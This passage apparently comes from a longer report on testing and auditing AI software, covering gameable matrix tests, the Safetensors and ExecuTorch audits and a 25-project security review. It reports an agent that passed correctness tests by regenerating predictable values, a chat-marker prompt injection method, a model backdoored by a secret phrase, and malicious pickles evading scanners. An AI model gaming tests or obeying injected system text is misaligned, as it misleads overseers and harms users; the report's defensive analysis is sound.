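For secret or unreadable code, Demmel and colleagues try to design tests that take more time to game than gaming saves. They work on matrix multiplication, where some fast methods, such as Strassen's, are less accurate than the ordinary one. In one test, they built matrices so that 16 entries of the product should be exactly zero. Strassen's method got 15 of them wrong because its rounding errors left tiny values there. An audience member at a talk pointed out that code could cheat by setting every tiny value to zero.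 With that trick and some rescaling, the same method got all 16 right. The researchers then changed the test so that eight of the 16 correct answers were tiny but not zero, and the cheating version got 8 wrong.

They also propose to hide several such tests at random positions inside one large multiplication. Their code is public and comes with default random seeds so anyone can repeat a result, but they advise testers to use their own secret seeds. A developer who wanted to cheat would have to search every input for disguised test cases, which would slow the program down. They have no proof that this is enough, and they expect people to find new tricks. Their grades also apply only to the matrix sizes and hardware that the tester tried.

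Mathematical proof could cover the inputs that tests miss. Fountoulakis and colleagues are building a library of computer-checked theorems that bound the error of numerical methods, and they plan a system that would use these bounds to choose tests and record what it checked. The existing theorems assume that no number becomes too large or too small for the computer to represent. They do not yet cover infinite and undefined values, which the winning kernel returned. A proof about a method also does not show that the compiled program follows it.

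They also aim to certify each answer as the program returns it. For QR, a user could check every output against the competition's two tolerances and call NVIDIA's routine when an output exceeds either one. This would catch the failures the audit found, whichever path produced them. But the check requires multiplying large matrices, which would use up some of the time the fast kernel saves.

### Why learned models are harder to test

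All these remedies rely on a rule that separates right answers from wrong ones. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, explain why people often fail to write such a rule down. They had an agent speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The program became six times faster because it had stopped storing the values. It still passed every correctness test because the test values were predictable and it could regenerate them when asked. Nobody had thought to write down the requirement that the program store the values it was given.

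People also discover some requirements only by watching a system work. In one example from Krentsel and colleagues, a company realises only after an agent has paid a large refund that such refunds need human approval. The researchers add that a program trained to imitate people's past verdicts could match all of them and still judge a new case differently than people would.

In their view, checking is easier when an authoritative document specifies what people want, a stable interface limits what the program can encounter, or an existing program shows the right behaviour. Matrix software has all three. An assistant that answers email has none of them to the same degree. Two competent people may disagree on whether a reply was tactful or a request was harmful, so a pass or fail depends partly on the tester's own judgement.

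Many language models also generate text partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in one of every 50 runs of a task. A single run has a 98% chance of showing no error, and by the 3/*n* rule a tester would need 150 clean runs of that task to rule out that rate. Running 300 different tasks once each gives evidence about the average task, whereas running three tasks 100 times each gives good evidence about those three and almost none about the others. This randomness also affects the safety scores that developers publish for their models.

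Turning off a language model's random choice of words does not always make its output repeatable. Demmel and colleagues note that parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes how the sum is rounded. Matrix software can allow for the difference with a tolerance, but in a language model even a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and everything the model writes afterwards may change too.

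## Safetensors: an outside audit of code that already had tests

The matrix kernels failed on inputs that the competition's organisers had not tried. The tests for Safetensors, a library that saves and loads model weights, had a similar gap. They covered more than 87% of its lines on average, but few of them used a malformed file. In March 2023, two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits examined the library for a week and reported ten problems.

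Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing AI models, released safetensors in September 2022 to replace model files that could run code on the computer of anyone who opened them.

### Model files that run code

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving objects, and PyTorch, the main software for developing models, uses it by default. A pickle file is a list of instructions, which a small interpreter inside Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Some of these instructions import a function by name and call it. This has honest uses, since some objects need a function to restore them, but it also lets the author of a file choose what runs on the reader's computer:

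```python
class Model:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("this ran during loading",))
```

When a program saves an object of this class, Python writes the function's name and argument into the file. When someone loads the file, Python calls the function. Here the function only prints a message, but an attacker could name `os.system` instead and run any command, even if the victim never uses the model after loading it.

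Security researchers have warned about the dangers of pickle files since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Some malicious pickle files on Hugging Face steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the computer. Scanners check the functions a file calls against a list of forbidden ones. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. One used functions missing from the lists, and the other called forbidden functions indirectly.

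A restricted loader instead permits only functions on a short approved list. PyTorch has had one since 2022 and turned it on by default from version 2.6, as its *BC-Breaking Change* explains. The loader also blocks some harmless models. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found 219 (15.4%) with at least one model it could not load. The developers of flair, a language-processing library, switch the restricted loader off for this reason.

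PickleBall, the researchers' tool, reads a library's source code to work out which functions the library's harmless models need. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. Safetensors files contain no instructions, so there is no need to tell safe instructions from malicious ones.

### What a safetensors file contains

A safetensors file holds tensors, which are grids of numbers, and a description of them. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies three parts. In a made-up file with a single 2-by-2 tensor called `grid`, they would be:

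| Part | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | 8 bytes | The number 60 |
| Header | 60 bytes | The name, number type, shape and position of each tensor |
| Data | 16 bytes | Four numbers of 4 bytes each |

The header is written in JSON, a common text format for names and values:

```
{"grid":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

To load the file, the library reads the length, then the header, and checks that the sizes agree. It then returns bytes 0 to 16 of the data as a grid of 32-bit numbers. It never calls a function named in the file. Hugging Face says the library has about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for the software behind H5, an older format.

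The simplicity of safetensors limits what it can store. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) notes that the format cannot save a model's architecture or the state of an unfinished training run, so some developers still need another format. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Many of these also offered a safetensors version, since publishers often keep the old file after converting a model.

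### Who ordered the audit and what they asked

*Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) and *SafeTensors* (Trail of Bits, 2023), the firm's own record of the job, both name EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, as the client. But according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face ordered the audit, in close collaboration with EleutherAI and the company Stability AI.

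The three organisations that commissioned the audit wanted a good result. Hugging Face had written the library, and all three planned to make safetensors their default format. Their announced plan was to verify that the library was safe and next make it a core part of Hugging Face's software. Trail of Bits had no such interest in the format, though it was working for clients who did. The three organisations agreed to publish the full report, so readers can compare it with the announcement.

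The auditors set out to answer four main questions:

- Could an attacker use the library to run code remotely or to make a program stop working?
- Does the library check a file well enough while loading it?
- Do the tests cover enough of the code, including its response to invalid or hostile files?
- Is the format described precisely enough that different programs will read the same file in the same way?

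The auditors had the source code and documentation and examined one fixed version from 20 to 24 March 2023, spending two person-weeks in total. They delivered a draft on 27 March, reviewed Hugging Face's fixes on 26 April and completed the report on 3 May.

### What the existing evidence had missed

Before the audit, Safetensors already had tests, as well as fuzzers for the code that loads files. Its developers had written it in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and the core library never used Rust's option to switch off some of those protections. The auditors ran two static analysis tools that look for poor Rust code and found nothing serious. Other tools found no outdated Rust dependencies and none with known vulnerabilities. The auditors rated memory safety "strong", their highest rating, but rated arithmetic, data handling and documentation "weak".

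None of the ten findings was high severity. Three were medium, three low and three informational, and the auditors could not determine the severity of the other one. They linked findings 5, 6 and 9 to the output of a tool. For the other findings, the last column of the table below is a judgement about what could have exposed the fault.

| Finding | Severity | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The library accepts extra data after the last tensor | Medium | A human reader, who must first decide that such a file is invalid; then a simple test |
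| 2. A size calculation can overflow | Medium | A test with an enormous tensor, or a static rule against unchecked multiplication |
| 3. The library accepts tensors with no elements | Informational | A property test, but a human must decide whether this is a fault |
| 4. A request for part of a tensor can run past its end | Low | A test with an out-of-range request |
| 5. Few tests use hostile input | Medium | A coverage tool, if someone looks at which lines never ran |
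| 6. Saving a file can crash the program if the header cannot be written as JSON | Informational | A static tool with rules the auditors wrote |
| 7. Programs can disagree about repeated names in the header | Low | A human reader, or a test that gives one file to several programs |
| 8. The tool that converts pickle files can run code hidden in them | Undetermined | A static rule against unrestricted pickle loading |
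| 9. The project does not fix the versions of most Python dependencies | Low | A static tool that checks dependencies |
| 10. The library neither checks for infinite or undefined numbers nor warns about them | Informational | A human reader |

The average coverage figure didn't reveal the weakness in finding 5. Dahlgren and colleagues considered the 87% average sufficient, but many of the lines the tests never ran were the ones that should reject a bad file. Those lines matter most in a library built to open files from untrusted sources.

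The second finding is a fault that ordinary files never trigger. The library multiplied a tensor's dimensions to find how many numbers it held. In the released version, a product of 2⁶⁴ or more wrapped around to start again from zero. If a header declares a tensor with 2 rows and 9,223,372,036,854,775,810 columns, the true product is 2⁶⁴ + 4, but the computer stores 4. At 4 bytes per number, a file with only 16 bytes of data then passes the size check.

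A program that then tries to read part of this tensor is trying to read beyond the data. Rust checks for this and stops the program, whereas a program in a language without such checks might read whatever is next in memory. An attacker could therefore crash a service that opens uploaded models, but the auditors did not find a way to use the fault to run code.

They also wrote property tests, which saved random tensors, loaded them again and checked that nothing had changed. These tests start from valid tensors, so they cannot show whether the library rejects invalid files. Ordinary fuzzing would miss the first finding too, because the library did not crash when it loaded files with extra data.

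### One file, two models

The auditors singled out the first finding as the most notable. The small file above has 8 + 60 + 16 = 84 bytes. Suppose an attacker adds a 400-byte ZIP archive to the end, which makes 484 bytes. The old version of the library would have handled it as follows:

1. It read the header length, 60, and then the header.
2. It checked that the first tensor started at byte 0 of the data and that each later tensor started where the previous one ended. There was only one tensor, so this check passed.
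3. It checked that a 2-by-2 grid of 4-byte numbers needed 16 bytes, as the header declared.
4. It accepted the file without comparing those 16 bytes with the 416 bytes that followed the header.

A program that reads ZIP archives can open the same file, because the ZIP format allows other data to come before the archive. The model library Keras stores its models as ZIP archives, so the archive could be a Keras model. One program would then load the attacker's harmless model from the first 84 bytes, and another would load a different model from the last 400. A company could examine the first model, approve the file and then run the second.

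A polyglot is a file that is valid in two formats. The auditors made working examples that combined safetensors with four other formats. They also made their PDF report a valid ZIP archive that contains the examples.

Hugging Face fixed the fault with one comparison. The library now adds the sizes of the header length field, the header and the declared data, and rejects the file if the total differs from its actual size. In this example the total is 84 bytes and the file is 484, so the library rejects it. The check also catches files that are too short, which could previously crash a program that tried to read a missing tensor.

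The rule against unused data does not prevent every polyglot, although Hugging Face now states in its format description that it prevents them. The library does not examine the values in a tensor, so an attacker could declare a second tensor of 400 one-byte numbers and store the archive there. All the data would then belong to a tensor, and the file would still end in a valid ZIP archive. The extra tensor would appear in the header, though, where a careful reader could notice it.

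### What "resolved" meant

In their fix review, the auditors marked nine of the ten findings as resolved. Hugging Face had changed the library's code for findings 1, 2, 4 and 6, added tests for finding 5 and set versions for the Python dependencies. It had responded to findings 7 and 10 only by improving the documentation.

Documentation was a weak remedy for finding 7. A header might list `grid` twice, with a different position each time. Hugging Face's library rejected such a header, but Python's standard JSON reader keeps the last entry and a popular Go reader uses the first. Programs built on the Python and Go readers would therefore load different numbers from the same file. The format description now forbids repeated names and warns that some programs may not enforce this.

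Finding 8 concerned a script that converts pickle files to safetensors. The script must load a pickle file before converting it, and it did so without restriction. A user who converted a suspicious model to make it safe could therefore run the malicious code inside it. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, which the auditors accepted as a resolution.

The auditors left the severity of this fault undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers. Hugging Face's *What is safetensors ?* directs users to an online converter and explains that a malicious file converted there would harm the company's site, not the user's computer.

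The one unresolved finding was that safetensors accepted tensors with no elements. Hugging Face started rejecting them, then found that PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors in legitimate models, and reversed the change.

### "Significant flaws" and "safe"

Dahlgren and colleagues wrote that the audit had "uncovered significant flaws" that could affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. EleutherAI called safetensors safe in the headline of its announcement of the same audit.

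The auditors' phrase sounds more alarming than their ratings. They found nothing of high severity and listed only the first finding under the heading for significant flaws. EleutherAI's announcement accurately reported that the auditors had found missing checks, an imprecise format description and room for better tests. It also linked to the full report and acknowledged that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

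But the announcement left out the three "weak" ratings, the size of the audit and the auditors' warning that their list was not comprehensive. It also said the audit had found no "critical security flaw leading to arbitrary code execution", although Finding 8 was a way to execute arbitrary code. The statement is defensible because the fault was in a conversion script and the auditors never rated it critical. Still, anyone who read only the announcement would not learn that a tool in the same repository could run an attacker's code.

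The audit supports the claim that loading a safetensors file with the audited version of Hugging Face's library will not run code chosen by an attacker. This claim is narrower than the headline and specifies the version, the use, the harm and the attacker. A single working attack file would disprove it, so it does not need to include a failure rate.

There is fairly good evidence that loading a safetensors file does not run arbitrary code. Two specialists with full access looked for such an attack in a small library and did not find one. The design is probably stronger evidence than their unsuccessful search, since the format has no instruction for calling a function and Rust turned the memory faults they did find into crashes. Hugging Face's format description makes much the same claim, defining "safe" as being able to use a randomly downloaded file without running arbitrary code.

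Several of the audit's findings contradicted the claim that a hostile file cannot crash the library. The audit also does not cover other programs that read the format, such as the independent Python reader that accepted repeated names. Later writers have overlooked some of these distinctions. Kellas and colleagues describe safetensors as a format considered secure after independent audits, but Dahlgren and colleagues examined one library and criticised the format's own description.

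### A safe file can hold a harmful model

A developer could train two versions of a model, one that refuses to help with a dangerous request and another that helps whenever the request contains a secret phrase. Saved as safetensors, the two files can have identical headers and the same size, and differ only in their numbers. The library loads both correctly, but it was not designed to detect which numbers lead to which behaviour and cannot do so.

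The harm can be the same as in a pickle attack. In the four-line agent from the section on SafeAI, a model trained to output a destructive command could delete a folder even if the web page were harmless. The model file would run no code while loading, but the agent would later run the model's command. To find this danger, an auditor would have to test the model or examine the agent's permissions.

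The rest of a download can also be dangerous. A safetensors file does not contain the model's architecture, so the user needs other code to rebuild the model, and that code may come from the same untrusted source.

In April 2026 the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, took over safetensors as a hosted project. In *PyTorch Foundation adds Safetensors for safer AI models*, Mitchell (2026) quotes the foundation's director, Mark Collier, as saying that the library "ensures secure model distribution". This claim is broader than protection from code execution, because an attacker who took over a publisher's account could replace the weights with altered ones in a valid safetensors file. Mitchell describes the issue more precisely as how people package and share models, not the models themselves.

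### The long-term advice by 2026

The auditors paired most of their immediate fixes with long-term advice. By the time safetensors joined the foundation, Hugging Face had adopted the advice about testing and maintenance but not the proposals to redesign the format.

| Advice from 2023 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Document the format thoroughly | Mostly adopted |
| Test invalid files and use property tests | Adopted |
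| Measure test coverage regularly and automate dependency updates | Adopted |
| Check all arithmetic on untrusted values for overflow | Adopted for reading file headers, but not everywhere |
| Replace the JSON header with a custom binary one | Not adopted |
| Add a file signature and a version number | Not adopted |

Before the audit, Safetensors' published description of its format was only a few lines long. The current description has rules for repeated names, empty tensors, unused data and undefined numbers. It still leaves the details of JSON to whatever the Rust library serde_json accepts, a dependence the auditors had criticised.

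The tests changed more. Safetensors 0.7.0 was the stable release when the project joined the foundation. Its main source file, *tensor.rs*, contains a test that adds 34 bytes to a valid file and checks that the library rejects it. Other tests cover missing data, oversized headers and impossible tensor shapes. The file also includes a property test much like the auditors', but with 20 random cases instead of their 100. One function that builds tensors in memory still multiplies dimensions without checking for overflow, but the code that reads headers from files does check.

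Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, lists a coverage tool among the project's automatic jobs. It also lists 13 changes by Dependabot, a program that proposes dependency updates.

Following the advice on JSON and signatures would have meant changing every file. A signature is a fixed series of bytes at the start of a file that identifies its format, and it makes some polyglots harder to build. The auditors knew that people already used safetensors, and urged Hugging Face to add a signature and version number before the format spread further. Instead, the three organisations used the audit to justify making safetensors the default. Each new file made a redesign harder. By April 2026, tens of thousands of models used the format, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), which also promised users "no breaking changes".

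The code has also changed since the audit. The release history from Patry, Georges and De Kok, the library's listed authors, shows 17 stable releases between the fix review and September 2026. None of them was the 1.0 release that EleutherAI had announced for the near future. Developers have added number types smaller than one byte, so the library now calculates tensor sizes in bits, using code that the auditors did not see.

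Some faults that the audit addressed may have remained afterward. About 20 months after the auditors marked finding 4 as resolved, a user reported a crash from an out-of-range index in the same source file (Ecosyste.ms, *GitHub / huggingface/safetensors issues and pull requests*). A contributor then proposed returning an error instead.

The format description requires every header to begin with an opening brace. Safetensors 0.3.3, released in August 2023, enforced this rule, but the developers have since disabled the check. In version 0.7.0 it is still in the source file, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0. The library therefore accepts a header that starts with a space, while a program that follows the written rule would reject it. The auditors had warned about this kind of disagreement between programs.

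## Twenty-five open-source AI projects: which practices they followed

Safetensors had tests, fuzzers and an outside audit, an unusual amount of evidence for an open-source AI project. In late 2024 and early 2025, Adam and David Korczynski of the security firm Ada Logics examined it again, along with 24 other popular projects. Their paper, *A security health check of 25 popular open source AI/LLM projects*, reports that 19 of the 25 ran no static analysis for security faults and only two had fuzz tests.

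### An audit the projects did not ask for

Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for open-source security work, funded the audit with support from the non-profit Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF). The auditors chose projects for their popularity, their activity on GitHub and their relevance to AI development. The projects ranged from 1,900 GitHub stars, for chatgpt-web, to 172,000, for the agent program AutoGPT. Eight of the projects are tools for training models. Others run language models or help developers build applications on them.

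The auditors did not coordinate with the maintainers beforehand, so no project could steer them towards its best code or tidy up first, as a paying client might. But maintainers also had no chance to explain how they meant people to use the software, or to mention checks they ran in private. Ada Logics sells audits, so it has some interest in showing that projects need them, but anyone can repeat most of its counts from the public repositories.

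Alpha-Omega's own funding comes from industry. Its *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* announces a $12.5 million investment from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the investment jointly.

### What the projects did

| Practice | Result among the 25 projects |
|---|---|
| Static analysis for security | 19 ran none, five had some, and one ran it on every change |
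| Fuzzing | Two had fuzz tests, but neither ran them continuously |
| Dependencies | 20 had some with known vulnerabilities |
| Automatic dependency updates | 11 used them |
| Security policy, which explains how to report a vulnerability | 16 had none |
| Approval of changes by two maintainers | None required it consistently |
| Checking signatures, checksums or provenance of data | None did |

Five of the projects had 100 or more vulnerable dependencies. These counts can overstate the danger, because a faulty package harms users only if the program runs the faulty code, and in a few projects most of the vulnerable packages appeared only in example code. Only five of the 25 projects had no vulnerable dependencies, so at least six of the 11 with automatic updates still had some.

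OpenSSF's badge requires projects to publish a procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. The 16 projects without a security policy would probably have failed this criterion, which the much smaller SafeAI meets. Korczynski and Korczynski suggest that a project may lack a policy because nobody has reported a vulnerability to it yet. At least four of the 16 do not fit this explanation, because 13 projects had published vulnerabilities in the previous two years and only nine had a policy.

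The standard for reviewing changes was strict. It required approval by two maintainers who had not worked on the change, which is impossible for a project with only two. But many projects also merged changes that nobody had reviewed, which would fail even a much milder standard.

Weak security practices are common outside AI too. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) ran OpenSSF's Scorecard on 3,248 research repositories and found an average score of 3.5 out of 10. It cites averages of about 4.8 for npm and PyPI packages.

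### Ten vulnerabilities in 100 hours

The auditors spent four hours reading the code of each project, or 100 hours in all. By comparison, Trail of Bits had spent two person-weeks on Safetensors alone. Before each review, the auditors considered who used the software, how they deployed it and which parts received untrusted input. They then looked for critical faults, both traditional ones and those on the AI risk list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance.

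They found ten AI-specific vulnerabilities. Of the vulnerabilities the 25 projects had published in the previous two years, only one was of a type on OWASP's AI list, and even that was a traditional fault that could also lead to prompt injection.

Several of the ten were prompt injections. Two others arose because an application downloaded data for a model to read or train on without checking that it was the expected data. Anyone who took over the server could have replaced the data with something harmful.

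The auditors also describe an application that answers questions about a user's documents and images. By controlling one of the files, they made the model give harmful health advice, ignore other files and contradict them. They could not trace this to a line of code, and they concede that no available mechanism reliably separates harmful files from harmless ones. The application's developers could therefore reasonably call this a limit of current language models rather than a bug. For a user, it still disproves any claim that the application is safe with untrusted files, which it is meant to handle.

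Fuzzing found far more bugs than reading the code did. The auditors wrote fuzz tests for one project, whose programming language does not protect against memory errors, and added it to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs such tests continuously. The tests have since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. This is weak evidence about the other 24 projects, because the auditors chose one where fuzzing was likely to find bugs. But it does show that a popular project can still contain many bugs that a standard tool would find.

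### How a user's text becomes a system message

One of the prompt injections exploited how an application sends a conversation to a model. The application joins all the messages into one text, with markers showing where each message starts and ends. A system message, which carries the developer's instructions, has different markers from a user's message, and models learn in training to give it more weight.

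The application inserted users' text without removing any markers from it. An attacker could therefore write a single message with these parts:

1. A harmless greeting, followed by the marker that ends a user's message.
2. The marker that starts a system message, followed by an instruction to persuade the victim to send the attacker money.
3. The marker that starts a new user message, followed by another greeting, so that the rest of the conversation still looks normal.

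The application treats all of this as one user message, but the model receives what looks like a genuine system message in the middle. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the general problem that the model receives one continuous stream of text and must infer which parts carry authority. The semicolon in the four-line agent from the section on SafeAI caused a similar problem by ending one command and starting another. The application could have removed the markers from users' text or replaced them with harmless characters.

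An ordinary code scanner tends to miss this fault because joining pieces of text is harmless in most programs, and a call to a language model may not be on the scanner's list of dangerous functions. If the call were added to the list, the scanner would flag every chatbot, because they all pass users' text to a model. To find the fault, the scanner would have to identify which markers the model responds to and check whether the program removes them.

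The scanner also has trouble following the attack through a call to a model. *Sightline* (2026) explains that no code describes what happens inside the call, so an analyser has to guess which parts of the prompt affected the answer. A wrong guess leads to a false alarm or a missed attack.

Scanners have started to cover part of the problem. GitHub's announcement of CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026) describes a new rule for JavaScript and TypeScript. The rule detects untrusted user text that flows into a system prompt, according to the *CodeQL documentation*. The rule might still miss the auditors' example, where the application put the attacker's text in an ordinary user message and only the markers turned it into a system message.

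### Does "no published vulnerabilities" mean safe?

Twelve of the 25 projects had published no vulnerabilities in the previous two years. Korczynski and Korczynski looked for signs of earlier security work in these 12 projects and found none, so a company choosing between two libraries might be wrong to prefer one of these to a library with published vulnerabilities.

The more thoroughly a project has been examined, the stronger the evidence that a lack of published vulnerabilities provides for its safety. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all projects contain a serious fault, and that competent examiners find and publish 80% of such faults. If examiners have studied a project and published nothing, the chance that it has a serious fault drops from one in two to one in six. If nobody has looked, the chance is still one in two.

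*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) applies the same reasoning to libkrun, a program for isolating other software. Libkrun had no published vulnerabilities in about 72,000 lines of code, which the paper calls "the absence of a finding, not the presence of soundness". Perhaps nobody had looked for any, or the developers had fixed faults without publishing them.

Safetensors is probably an example of the second explanation. Snyk, which maintains a vulnerability database, lists no vulnerabilities in the library itself, although Dahlgren and colleagues had reported ten problems in their published audit, three of medium severity. If Snyk's database is complete, Safetensors was also one of the 12 projects, and the statement that none of them showed signs of earlier security work is wrong.

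Even an official report may not reach the databases that companies search. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 250 security advisories on GitHub that had no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. It found no valid reason for the missing number in 172 of them.

Related programs can also have very different numbers of published vulnerabilities. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) counted 153 in the encryption library OpenSSL from 2010 to 2020, but only six in LibreSSL and one in BoringSSL, which both began as copies of OpenSSL's code. Some of the gap may be real, because the copies date from 2014 and their developers removed much of the old code. But according to the study, such totals are an unreliable sign of a project's security, because they also depend on how much attention a library gets and what its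 developers choose to report.

People have had less time to find and disclose faults in young projects. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers packages used by 52 open-source language models. Half of the known vulnerabilities in these packages had stayed undisclosed for more than 56 months, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. A two-year-old project could therefore have many faults, none of them published. The true delay may be longer, because the figures leave out faults not yet disclosed.

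The 25-project audit doesn't measure how much less safe the 12 projects with no published vulnerabilities were than the other 13. Korczynski and Korczynski report a correlation between a lack of security research and a lack of published vulnerabilities, but they don't say how much research the other 13 had received, or how many of the ten new vulnerabilities they found were in the 12. Every project got the same four hours, so comparing the new vulnerabilities in the two groups would have been a direct, if small, test of whether a project with no published vulnerabilities is safe.

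### How far the counts reach

Projects chosen for their popularity are a poor basis for estimating how common a practice is across all open-source AI. Well-known projects may have more volunteers and money than obscure ones, but some of the 25 had gained tens of thousands of stars within a few months, faster than their maintainers could develop security practices. Eight of the 25 come from Hugging Face, so one company's habits may account for a large share of any count. Even if the 25 were a random sample, finding 19 without security static analysis would be compatible with a true share of projects without it anywhere from about 55% to 91%.

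The auditors name the projects but do not say which project each finding concerns, to protect the projects and their users. A user of AutoGPT or LangChain therefore cannot learn from the report whether that project had a security policy at the time or contained any of the ten vulnerabilities. The auditors reported the faults privately to the maintainers but did not publish a review of the fixes, so readers don't know how many faults the maintainers fixed.

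### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later studies cover different projects, so they cannot show how the 25 have changed, but they found several of the same gaps. Liu and colleagues found at least one vulnerable dependency version in 75.8% of the language model repositories that listed their dependencies in a configuration file, close to the audit's 80%. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) ran static analysis on 222 open-source programs that connect AI agents to tools and flagged at least one weakness in 86% of them, though some of those warnings may be false alarms.

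Companies were more likely than the 25 projects to offer a way to report faults. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 64% of 264 AI vendors had a public reporting channel. Only 36% of the audited projects had a security policy. Companies with paying customers have more reason to provide a reporting channel, so the difference is not evidence of progress.

Published vulnerabilities now involve AI-specific risks more often than the audit's single earlier case would suggest. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) classified 100 security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 and linked 18 to prompt injection and 20 to giving a model too much freedom to act. But they found no new kind of coding fault, and most advisories described familiar faults, such as running untrusted text as a command. One advisory could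 also count under several risks. Part of the apparent increase may therefore come from looser labelling.

Funding and training can change a project's security practices quickly. GitHub runs a fund that pays open-source projects to improve their security and trains their maintainers. According to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026), 99% of the 67 projects in the third round finished with GitHub's core security features switched on. The maintainers of SciPy, a scientific computing library, said they had gone from no security scans to scans on every change. Across three rounds, the 138 participating projects also published 191 new vulnerabilities, so a project's record can look worse when its maintainers start paying attention to security. These figures come from GitHub and cover only projects that agreed to take part, and GitHub tied their funding to security improvements.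 LangChain joined the fourth round, but GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* gives no before-and-after figures for it.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, by Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), has the broadest recent count. It covers 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, as of May 2026. Of these, 137 had ordinary tests, 95 had tests aimed at security or safety, and only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. The researchers counted whether tests existed, not whether they worked, and did not measure how often reviewers working separately would have classified a project the same way.

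The developers of browser-use, an agent that operates a web browser, test that it refuses to visit forbidden sites and hides passwords from the model, but Dai and colleagues found no test of what it does when a web page contains hostile instructions. They also found no test for hostile instructions in AgentGPT, one of the 25 projects in the earlier audit, even though AgentGPT inserts text from outside sources into its prompts for summaries.

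## ExecuTorch and Patch the Planet: how much a short audit finds and misses

ExecuTorch is PyTorch's software for running AI models on phones and other small devices. In January and February 2026, three consultants from Trail of Bits spent a combined nine weeks on it, compared with the two weeks the firm had spent on the much smaller Safetensors library. They reported 42 faults, eight of them high-severity. In *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*, Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren (2026) wrote that they were convinced, based on this number, that more high-severity faults remained.

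### What nine weeks covered

OSTIF and Alpha-Omega, which had backed the review of 25 projects, also backed the ExecuTorch audit. An ExecuTorch model comes as a PTE file, which contains the weights and a list of operations. A C++ program loads the file and carries out the operations. The auditors mainly asked whether a malicious PTE file could corrupt that program's memory. In Safetensors, Rust had turned such faults into crashes, but a C++ program may keep running and overwrite its own data.

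The code was too large to read in nine weeks, so the auditors looked for common types of fault. They did not cover the layers that connect ExecuTorch to Android and iOS, or examine in depth the code for chips from Qualcomm, MediaTek and Samsung. They also paid less attention to the Python tools that create PTE files. A phone app may therefore depend on several parts that the audit left out or did not examine closely.

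Of the 42 findings, 32 concerned data that the program used without checking it properly. Because most findings were of this type, OSTIF advises that a complete review of the components would help.

Ready-made static analysis found almost nothing. Semgrep's existing rules produced no findings, Cppcheck produced none in ExecuTorch's own code, and CodeQL produced one. A project could therefore have met a rule against open static analysis findings while keeping almost all of ExecuTorch's faults. After finding some faults by other means, the auditors wrote five Semgrep rules for the same patterns and found 26 more instances. Fuzzing contributed to 23 of the 42 findings. ExecuTorch already had fuzz tests, but Cygan and colleagues found many severe faults with a new one they called relatively simple.

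### A comparison the wrong way round

One of the high-severity faults was a single reversed sign. Before using a tensor stored in the file, the program has to check that the file supplies enough bytes for it:

```
stored_size <= needed_size    # what the program checked
stored_size >= needed_size    # what it should have checked
```

Suppose a malicious file declares a tensor that needs 4,000 bytes but supplies only 40.

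1. The program compares the two sizes. Since 40 is less than 4,000, it accepts the file.
2. It sets the tensor's location to the 40-byte block.
3. It prepares to copy the user's input into the tensor. A second check compares the declared sizes of the input and the tensor, which are both 4,000 bytes, so this check passes too.
4. It writes 4,000 bytes from the start of the 40-byte block and overwrites 3,960 bytes of whatever comes next in memory.

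In the auditors' test, a copy of 16,777,216 bytes ran past the end of a 1,896-byte block of memory. An attacker who can influence what is written beyond the block may be able to take over the program.

In a valid file the two sizes are equal, so both versions of the check give the same answer. The developers could have tested thousands of valid models without noticing the mistake, but one test with too small a block would have exposed it. The auditors' fuzzer generated such a file, and the developers fixed the mistake by reversing the sign.

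### Ten weeks of repairs

The auditors delivered a draft on 17 February and reviewed the repairs from 27 to 29 April.

| Severity | Findings | Resolved | Partly resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 19 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Undetermined | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The partly resolved high-severity fault involves an outdated way of storing tensors in the file. The developers disabled it in the open-source version but still use it internally. They left two low-severity faults unfixed, one because its cause is in another project's code and the other because they had not agreed on a sensible size limit.

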